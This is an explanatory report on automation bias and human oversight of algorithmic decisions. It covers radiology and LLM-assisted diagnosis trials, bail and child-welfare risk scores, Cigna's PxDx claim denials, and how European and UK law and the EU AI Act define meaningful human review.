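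Radiologists gave AI too little weight in this experiment but made errors by following it in the others. These findings are compatible, because a doctor who gives every prediction half the weight it deserves will still move towards a wrong one, and will gain less than they should from a right one. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also probably trusted the AI more because it had just been right ten times in a row.

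#### Assigning each case to a doctor or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI then handles the cases where its prediction is good enough, and the radiologist handles those where contextual information matters more, without having to work out how much the AI's prediction adds. They reach the same conclusion in the August 2026 version.

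In MASAI, radiologists with AI did better than those without, which seems at odds with this result, but the two studies tested different things. MASAI compared a new procedure, in which often only one radiologist read each scan with AI, against reading by two radiologists without AI. Agarwal and colleagues studied what happened when a radiologist received a prediction. Part of MASAI's gain may have come from sorting the scans so that the riskiest got the most attention, which doesn't require a radiologist to combine probabilities correctly.

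### Planted errors in a language model's advice

A score or a mark on a scan comes with little explanation, whereas a language model such as ChatGPT explains its diagnosis in fluent prose. That explanation could make errors easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of physicians using a language model for diagnosis in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

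The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six fictitious cases, according to NEJM Clinician. They could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's suggestions had no errors, while the other's contained deliberate errors serious enough to matter to a patient. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions. In *Trust or Verify?*, registered before the trial, Akhtar (2025) planned for reviewers to score the answers without knowing which group a doctor belonged to.

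Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in medicine, reports that doctors in the error-free group averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The errors affected three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the affected cases was about 23 percentage points, twice the overall gap of 11.6.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT's advice were not enough to prevent its errors from lowering doctors' scores. It does not support either of Patel's claims, that exposure to AI caused the lower score and that education is not the problem. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the difference between them is the effect of its errors, and the trial can't show whether doctors do better or worse with ChatGPT than without it. Both groups had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained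 doctors would have missed more errors.

#### Telling doctors which advice to doubt

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the radiological society RSNA, lists safeguards that Dratsch suggested, such as displaying the AI's confidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), with 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which again contained planted errors.

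*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which some doctors saw two cues alongside ChatGPT's advice. The first was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to give doctors a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was an accuracy rating for the advice on each case, with a red, amber or green light. The software averaged ratings from three language models from different families to produce it. Doctors who saw the cues scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice.

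The doctors received both a general reminder to be careful and a case-by-case rating, so the trial can't separate their effects. But only the rating, if accurate, could help them identify which of the six cases had advice that was most likely to be wrong.

The other models did part of the checking in this arrangement. This should work well for errors that a researcher inserts into one model's advice, because the other models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Real errors may be harder to catch if the models were trained on similar material and make the same mistakes. A green light on wrong advice could then make a doctor less likely to question it.

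### Whether doctors keep their skill

All of these arrangements rely on doctors who can recognise a wrong answer, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose a skill they no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They investigated whether doctors who regularly use AI become worse at finding growths without it, and their results match the 6% fall mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

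According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, four Polish centres introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021, then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from before the introduction with 648 from afterwards, all done without AI. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 procedures.

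Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards the rate was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the fall.

Rogelberg (2025) writes in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. But there could be other explanations, because the random assignment took place only after AI was introduced and so doesn't make the earlier and later patients comparable. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed.

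The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Age had a much larger effect than exposure to AI, since patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. Even a modest change in the mix of patients could therefore have affected the result, as could a busier schedule or a change in staff routines at the same time.

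The study covers only about half a year, a short time for doctors with thousands of procedures behind them to lose a skill. They may instead have changed their behaviour, for example by searching less actively because they were used to the AI alerting them. That would still harm patients examined without AI, but it might be quicker to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI.

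MASAI provides a rough check on whether using AI makes radiologists worse at reading scans without it, because the radiologists who read scans with AI also read the standard group's scans. If their skills had declined, they would have found fewer cancers in the standard group, which would also have exaggerated the benefit of AI. They found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, about the same as the screening programme's rate of 5 per 1,000 when Lång and colleagues planned the trial, so there was no obvious loss of skill over 20 months.

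The radiologists did about half of their sessions without AI, though, which may have kept them in practice. A second reader could also make up for a lapse by the first. A programme that used AI for every scan would have neither protection. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time.

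## Judges and child-welfare screeners overriding risk scores

A risk score estimates how likely a harmful event is, based on records of similar cases. Many US states use risk scores in bail decisions (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025). A judge decides whether an arrested person can go home before trial, and the score estimates how likely that person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. The algorithm recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new arrest and releasing those who score lower, often with regular check-ins.

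The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the algorithm doesn't use. In one example, the defendant had scores of 4 and 5, and the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. But according to the report, the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering children, and a pretrial officer had noted signs of mental illness and a threat to others. Judges generally decide from this report before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

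The judges may override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason. They did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

### The outcome nobody can observe

When a judge detains someone unnecessarily, no later evidence reveals the mistake, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A cancer that a radiologist misses, by contrast, often comes to light later.

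Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 20 of 100 defendants. The judge releases 10 of those 20, and two of the 10 commit new crimes, so the other eight overrides did no harm. The judge also detains 10 people whom the algorithm would have released. The court's records would look the same whether all or none of those people would have committed crimes if released, so no one can tell from the records how many of the judge's overrides were mistakes.

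### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues found a way around this problem for 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest before the end of the case as misconduct, and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

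The release rate has to match because a lenient judge releases more high-risk people, which alone may raise the misconduct rate. Suppose a judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss court or get arrested, a rate of 16.7%. If the city had instead released the 90 people with the lowest scores, perhaps 13 would have done so, or 14.4%. The 2.2-percentage-point difference comes entirely from which people the judge chose.

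Nobody can directly observe the 13 in this example, because the judge detained some of those 90 people. Angelova and colleagues estimated it from other judges' cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their records show how that whole group behaves. For each score, the researchers plotted the defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate, drew a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release.

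An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The comparison with random release follows from two misconduct rates, though it sounds implausible. The rate was 15.9% among people the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. For both to be true, the 17% of defendants whom the judges detained must have had a misconduct risk of about 9%, lower than that of the people they released. The 9% is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

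The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was still 91% when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so different priorities, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates, don't explain the result. Racial fairness doesn't explain it either, because the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones. Although overrides can introduce prejudice, as in the earlier example of the loan officer, they can also reduce it. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in their release decisions than the algorithm would have had.

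### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify those six, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm and everyone else. On average, the first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the second group's was 1.5 points below.

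Judges who were better at overriding the algorithm did so about as often as the other judges, for people with similar scores and criminal records, so override rates would not have shown which judges were good at it. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the stronger group. Only a background in police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

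The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helps much in predicting risk. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors in the report, which do predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

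These priorities match the conditions that judges attached to release. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money, which some low-risk people can't pay and some high-risk people can. The stronger judges more often required supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Another judge had generally released that person, so the case gave almost no information about the next defendants.

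### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment by giving it to the court official in a random half of hearings. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to estimate the risks that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula combines these estimates with local policies to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go home without paying.

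In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the trial. The table uses counts from an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024).

| | Official without the score | Official with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
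| Official was more lenient than the score | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Official was harsher than the score | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **All cash bail decisions** | **25.2%** | **25.6%** |

Seeing the score raised agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%. The share of people who got cash bail barely changed, so the score mainly affected who got it.

Random assignment also helps with the unobserved outcomes, because the number of defendants who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both halves of the trial. Suppose each half has 100 defendants and that number is 75. If 60 of them receive a signature bond in the half without the score and 57 in the half with it, the score has led to three more unnecessary cash bails. Researchers don't know the true total, but the difference would be three whatever it was.

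Ben-Michael and colleagues used this logic to compare the official's decisions with and without the score. They counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime. The share of wrong decisions was practically the same with the score as without it.

The trial had no hearings in which the score alone decided, so comparing the score alone with the official gives only a range of possible results. The score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the official did. Whether it would have done worse overall depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. If both kinds count equally, the range for new crimes doesn't show which did better. The official was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as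 a release followed by a new crime. For violent crime, this threshold was only 0.35 in the 2024 version. The abstract's statement that the score alone performs worse than a judge is therefore too simple.

#### Why the results differ from the city's

The score did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but no better than the official in Dane County, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, so it couldn't do worse than a judge by being stricter. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the actual recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the official's decisions. A more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better.

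The Dane County results may also reflect one unusually good judge. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, note that an earlier analysis of the trial, which used nearly the same data, evaluated only one judge.

The score also seems to have been a weaker predictor there. In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Seeing the score did change officials' decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official did not. But 28% of defendants committed a new crime in the half of the trial with the score and 27% in the half without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did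 not change significantly.

Griffin and colleagues suggest bail itself may be the other reason. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently because of the bail decision. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime, although it could have spared people from paying bail or staying in jail unnecessarily.

Before these results were available, the county announced in a memo (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) that, from January 2020, officials would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

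#### Close calls and elections

A recommendation may matter most when the official has no strong view. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing where the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official said it was "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured the signature bond.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, measured how recommendations affect bail decisions by comparing cases where the judge's report included one with cases where it did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks in making a decision, presumably because the judge can partly blame the algorithm if it turns out badly.

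Public pressure can increase agreement with the algorithm without improving decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

### When the scores were wrong

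A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what happens when experienced staff receive wrong scores. Call screeners at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal risk is 18 or higher, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

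For some time, the software wrongly read certain facts about families as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with recalculated ones.

Nobody could ethically have given screeners wrong scores on purpose, but the fault created a natural experiment. It produced families with the same score on the screen but different recalculated scores. Screeners who relied on the score alone would have investigated both groups equally often. These are the approximate results for families with a displayed score of 11 to 15:

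| Recalculated score | Screeners chose to investigate | Investigated families who then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than displayed | nearly 60% | more than half |
| Same as or lower than displayed | about 30% | 15% |

The screeners investigated families with a falsely low score about twice as often as other families with the same displayed score. Investigators then decided that many of the families with falsely low scores needed services. When the mandatory label should have appeared but didn't, screeners investigated about as often as when it appeared, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

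Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with the mandatory label and 57% of those who had it by mistake. At lower displayed scores, whether the score was falsely high made little visible difference to how often they investigated. A needless investigation is less harmful than undetected abuse, but it still intrudes on a family.

The screeners did use the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

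#### What the screeners could see

The screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's records, which included correct values that the software had read as zero. If the software missed a family's earlier contact with child services, the screener could still find it. All of the screeners had worked without the score before 2016, so they knew how to interpret the records themselves.

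This probably explains the result better than any ability to recognise a bad score. The screen showed only a number, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if it had shown more. They also warn that screeners given a neat summary of the facts could have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The fault didn't affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the screeners would have noticed anyway. Some scores also changed because the records changed, for example when the person identified as the abuser turned out to be someone else. If investigations produced some of these changes, the recalculated scores partly reflect what the county learned after the screener's decision, which makes the screeners look more perceptive than they were.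 De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

The figures on services also have the selective labels problem, because they record investigators' decisions only for families that screeners referred for investigation.

### Trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills provide stronger evidence that child-welfare staff can use a score well. They ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The teams could consult a similar score, from 1 to 20, for a randomly chosen set of families.

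The researchers measured harm using hospital records, which didn't depend on whether anyone had investigated the family. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, the teams didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed, such as a new adult in the home. The improvement was mostly in complicated cases.

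Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule based on the score alone would have done worse than the teams that had the score. They couldn't test this directly, because law and practice ruled out letting the algorithm decide.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation with 4,752 children in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Some of that drop may be due to the foster placements, since a child who has left home is less likely to be the subject of another report about that home. The study found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

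### Information, feedback and consistency

The screeners in Allegheny County had much more independent information than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The screeners had the call and hundreds of facts in the county's records, while the judges had a short report and usually decided before they saw the defendant. But extra information helps only people who know which parts matter. The weaker and stronger judges read the same kind of report, but the weaker ones gave too much weight to a missing telephone number.

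Officials could learn from feedback which facts matter. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites research in which seeing the right answer after each case helped people judge their own accuracy and an AI's advice. Judges get only part of this feedback, because they can find out that someone they released committed a crime, but not whether someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. They may therefore become too strict with experience.

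In child protection, a wrong decision not to investigate is more likely to be discovered. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. A screener could learn from such cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues don't say whether Allegheny's screeners heard about them. None of these studies varied the feedback, so feedback is only a possible reason the screeners did better.

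The judges' clearest problem was inconsistency. Angelova and colleagues modeled each judge's decisions using the facts available to the algorithm, then estimated how the judges would have done if they had always followed their own usual pattern. The weaker judges would have seen less misconduct among the defendants they released. Their usual pattern explained only about 0.7 of the 3.5 points by which they fell short of the algorithm, and departures from that pattern explained most of the rest. The stronger judges did better than their usual pattern predicted, so their departures usually had a good reason.

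Child-welfare decisions may be more consistent because more people take part in them. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case, and the social workers in Grimon and Mills' study discussed each family as a team. However, agreeing with a score's advice is useful only if the advice is good. In Dane County, the score made decisions more consistent with its recommendations but no more accurate.

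A court could ban overrides, but that would also stop the judges who use them well. If it could identify those judges, it could let only them override the algorithm. Judges who did better in the first half of Angelova and colleagues' data tended to do better in the second half too, so skill at overriding is fairly stable. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to identify the skilled judges reliably.

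## Insurance denials signed in seconds, and the legal tests of real review

Allegheny County's screeners could see a family's earlier records as well as its risk score. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors signed denials prepared by software without opening the patient's file, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna rejects that description, and the dispute is now in court. The central question is what a doctor has to do before a decision counts as the doctor's own. European courts and legislators have had to address the same problem.

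### How Cigna denied a claim

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. After a doctor sent in a bill, software checked the procedure and diagnosis codes against this list. Cigna automatically paid claims that matched, and the software sent the rest to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denials.

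Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said one, who estimated that 50 claims took about 10 seconds.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test in late 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been difficult to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

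Denying small claims saved Cigna money only if nobody spent much time on them. According to former executives, an ordinary denial goes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

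### What the volume rules out

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that average, few claims could have been reviewed carefully. If a doctor spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, there would be no time left for the other 99.

Cigna says in court filings that the figure is inaccurate, but the number of denials alone is enough to rule out a review of each file. The table covers the three medical directors whose totals ProPublica published, on the assumption that each worked 40 eight-hour days in those two months and handled only PxDx denials.

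| Denials signed in two months | Most time available per claim | Working days needed at one minute per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 9.5 seconds | 252 |
| 80,000 | 14.4 seconds | 167 |
| 63,000 | 18.3 seconds | 131 |

At one minute per claim, the busiest of the three would have needed about a year to review two months of claims. Even a minute is very little time to open a patient's record, find the reason for a test and compare it with a coverage policy.

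Nine seconds might be enough to check two codes against a familiar policy, but the software had already done that. A doctor who sees only the information the software used can catch cases where it misapplied the list. But the evidence that a patient like van Terheyden needed the test despite mismatched codes is in the patient's file, so the catch rate for such errors is close to zero however conscientious the doctor is.

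Neither ProPublica nor Cigna reports what share of the denials were wrong. Many may have been right, since the list was meant to exclude tests that don't help patients. But the doctors signed too many denials for their review to have been the reason those were right.

### Cigna's defence

In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that 94% of PxDx claims are paid automatically and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. According to the company, the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and doctors in its network should not bill patients for the denied amount. It says the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the health plans.

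The 94% figure measures how often the codes matched, not whether the remaining 6% of claims deserved to be denied, so it has the same weakness as an override rate. Cigna's account also conflicts with that of Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list. Muney defended PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

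Cigna also says that a doctor whose claim was denied can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically. That suggests that some mismatches occur only because the claim is missing information that the treating doctor has. Cigna could have asked a clarifying question before it refused to pay, such as whether the patient had another diagnosis. A denial letter can also bring out that information, but only if someone responds, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For the nerve test, that would mean about 890 appeals a year and nearly 17,000 uncontested denials.

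### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead on 31 March 2025. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that it met this requirement because its medical directors were the ones using PxDx. He wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language.

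At this stage, a judge decides only whether the patients have stated a plausible claim, not whether it is true. Drozd allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients benefits, because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six patients from the case, because Cigna said PxDx had not processed their insurance claims.

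So a company can lose a case over who made the decision, even if the decision was correct. If the plan promises a doctor's judgement, a patient who didn't receive it can complain, whether or not the doctor would have approved payment for the test.

In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients call the doctors' part in the process "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna replies in the same report that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical literature. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

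A fourth patient left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Later that month, the parties were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone with a PxDx denial. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. The evidence that would settle how long the doctors spent, and on what, may therefore come out only then. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

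### California's response

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, state law already left decisions on medical necessity to licensed physicians or other competent health professionals before PxDx became public. But a doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds is still a licensed physician, so a law that specifies only who must decide leaves room for the argument Cigna made about its plans.

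California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025 according to the law firm Proskauer, is more specific about what the professional must do. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024) refers to news reports of insurers using algorithms to deny necessary care.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision by considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, their medical history. The software must also use such information rather than rely solely on data about groups. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even to a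 system that only matches codes. It also covers reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna used PxDx.

The law requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically and open it to inspection by regulators, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or require insurers to measure how many wrong denials their doctors catch. Regulators could compare the number of denials with the doctors' working hours, as in the table above, which would expose the most extreme cases. A doctor who spends three minutes on each file and agrees with the software every time would be much harder to assess.

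### Who decides under European data protection law

The same problem has arisen in European law since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

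Companies have a reason to add a person to the process, because the word "solely" in Article 22 excludes decisions with real human involvement. Two rulings in 2023 made it harder to avoid the article with a person's signature alone.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had.

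The other case, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that it merely supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer could be left without an explanation, because the bank might not know how the score worked and the agency would not have to explain it.

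In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) emphasise that, under this ruling, a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has the power to decide otherwise. It depends on how far the score determined the result in practice. By this standard, Cigna's process would probably count as automated if a European insurer used it, because the doctors had the authority to reject a denial but no time to find a reason to.

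Courts still have to decide how much a human decision-maker can rely on an automated score. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. But high agreement may also mean that the score is good and the reviewer knows it. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed the bail algorithm in 82% of cases, and most of them would have made better decisions if they had followed it more often. If a court treated frequent agreement as proof of rubber-stamping, companies would have a reason to encourage overrides, whether or not these improved decisions. The Amsterdam court avoided this problem by examining what the reviewers knew and did.

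### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines the term more directly. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

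The Act is clearer than the GDPR that a token human role doesn't count, but whether humans were meaningfully involved matters less under the Act. The GDPR prohibits significant automated decisions with some exceptions, while the UK now permits most of them as long as the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data, so an insurer using a system like PxDx in the UK would still have a strong reason to claim that its doctors were meaningfully involved.

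Information Commissioner's Office guidance issued under the earlier law gives some idea of what that would take. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh it, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account. Doctors who never open the file would fail that last requirement, however long they spent on each code.

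These tests protect against a reviewer who does nothing, but much less against one who tries to correct errors and fails. The Greek teachers who left about half of a grading error in place had the authority, the subject knowledge and all the relevant information, so their involvement was presumably meaningful in the legal sense.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than data protection law by regulating the conditions of oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

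- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

For most systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the organisations that use the systems, called deployers, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

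The Act originally set most of these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, they would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

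#### Can a regulator enforce awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will be easy to enforce. A provider could read it as a duty to notify and add a line to the manual saying that people tend to rely too much on AI. They reject this reading because the Act requires effective oversight, so a provider should have to check that its measures work. Skitka's flight experiment supports their concern, since reminders to verify made no difference and training reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

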